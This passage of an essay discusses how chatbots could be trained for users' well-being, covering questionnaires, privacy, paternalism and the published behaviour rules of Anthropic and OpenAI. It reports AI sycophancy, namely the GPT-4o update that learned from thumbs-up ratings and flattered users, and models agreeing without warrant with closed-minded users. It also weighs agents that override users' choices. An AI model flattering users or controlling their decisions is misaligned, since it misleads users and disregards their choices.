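Developers could train against this in several ways. The one that takes the least work is to score single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's point of view. Someone would first have to check that these features do lead to better lives. It takes more work to train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The method that takes the most is to wait, ask people whether they regret what they did, and favour the kinds of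 conversation that led to less regret.

Researchers could also follow up after days or weeks with established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. These are better than a thumbs-up in one way, because they ask about the user's life and not about the chatbot. But one conversation is a small part of anyone's life. If good advice raised life satisfaction by a twentieth of a standard deviation, a company would need about 6,300 people with each version of the chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A large company could easily find that many people and learn which of two versions was better for them, but the questionnaire would not show which of the chatbot's replies had helped. *Position* sensibly suggests using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them.

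Even a good questionnaire depends on people's own judgement. If the agent had made Ines dependent on it, she might report that her life had never been better. Her bank balance and the number of friends she still saw would also be useful, but collecting such facts about millions of users would seriously invade their privacy. *Position* acknowledges this risk and proposes collecting minimal data, with users' consent. It also argues that companies already train on engagement, which affects people's lives without anyone checking how.

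### Paternalism

Ines may also disagree with the agent's programmers about what is good for her. She might prefer two years of running a café and losing money to a lifetime of wondering whether it would have worked. An agent that tried to maximise her welfare as its programmers defined it could steer her away from the café.

*Position* answers that users should choose the mode, hear a brief reason whenever the model pushes back, and be free to overrule it. It concedes that default settings and labels would still influence people. The people who most need a coach may also be the least likely to ask for one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models give unwarranted agreement more often to users who seem closed to disagreement. Such users would probably leave the coach switched off, and switching it on for them would be paternalistic.

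Much of the problem goes away if the agent informs people without trying to control what they do. Nora told her client that the restaurant was a bad idea, but she didn't freeze the account or ring the brother. If the agent corrects Ines, the decision is still hers, and she can make it better than if the agent had flattered her. Paternalism is a stronger objection to an agent that pursues welfare by any available means than to one that tells people the truth and then helps with whatever they lawfully decide to do. The truthful agent will let some people make mistakes that the other would have prevented.

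### What developers tell their models to do

Two leading companies have published rules for how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its model, Claude, and the company uses it in training. Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that telling someone something hard to hear can be a way of caring for them, as long as it isn't harsh. She adds that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic".

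OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reports that the company expanded it to 63 pages, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), a set of research notes, quotes the February 2025 version, which allows the assistant to push back politely when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests".

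Both companies therefore reject the idea that a model should just please its users. Written rules can also express distinctions that a rating can't, such as the one between comforting someone and agreeing with them. But a rule affects behaviour only as far as training makes the model follow it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's answers might not always live up to the constitution, though it reports in a separate account of how it protects users' well-being that it has reduced sycophancy in its models. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update about ten weeks after introducing its rule about pushing back. The update had learned from users' thumbs-up ratings, and it flattered users despite the rule.
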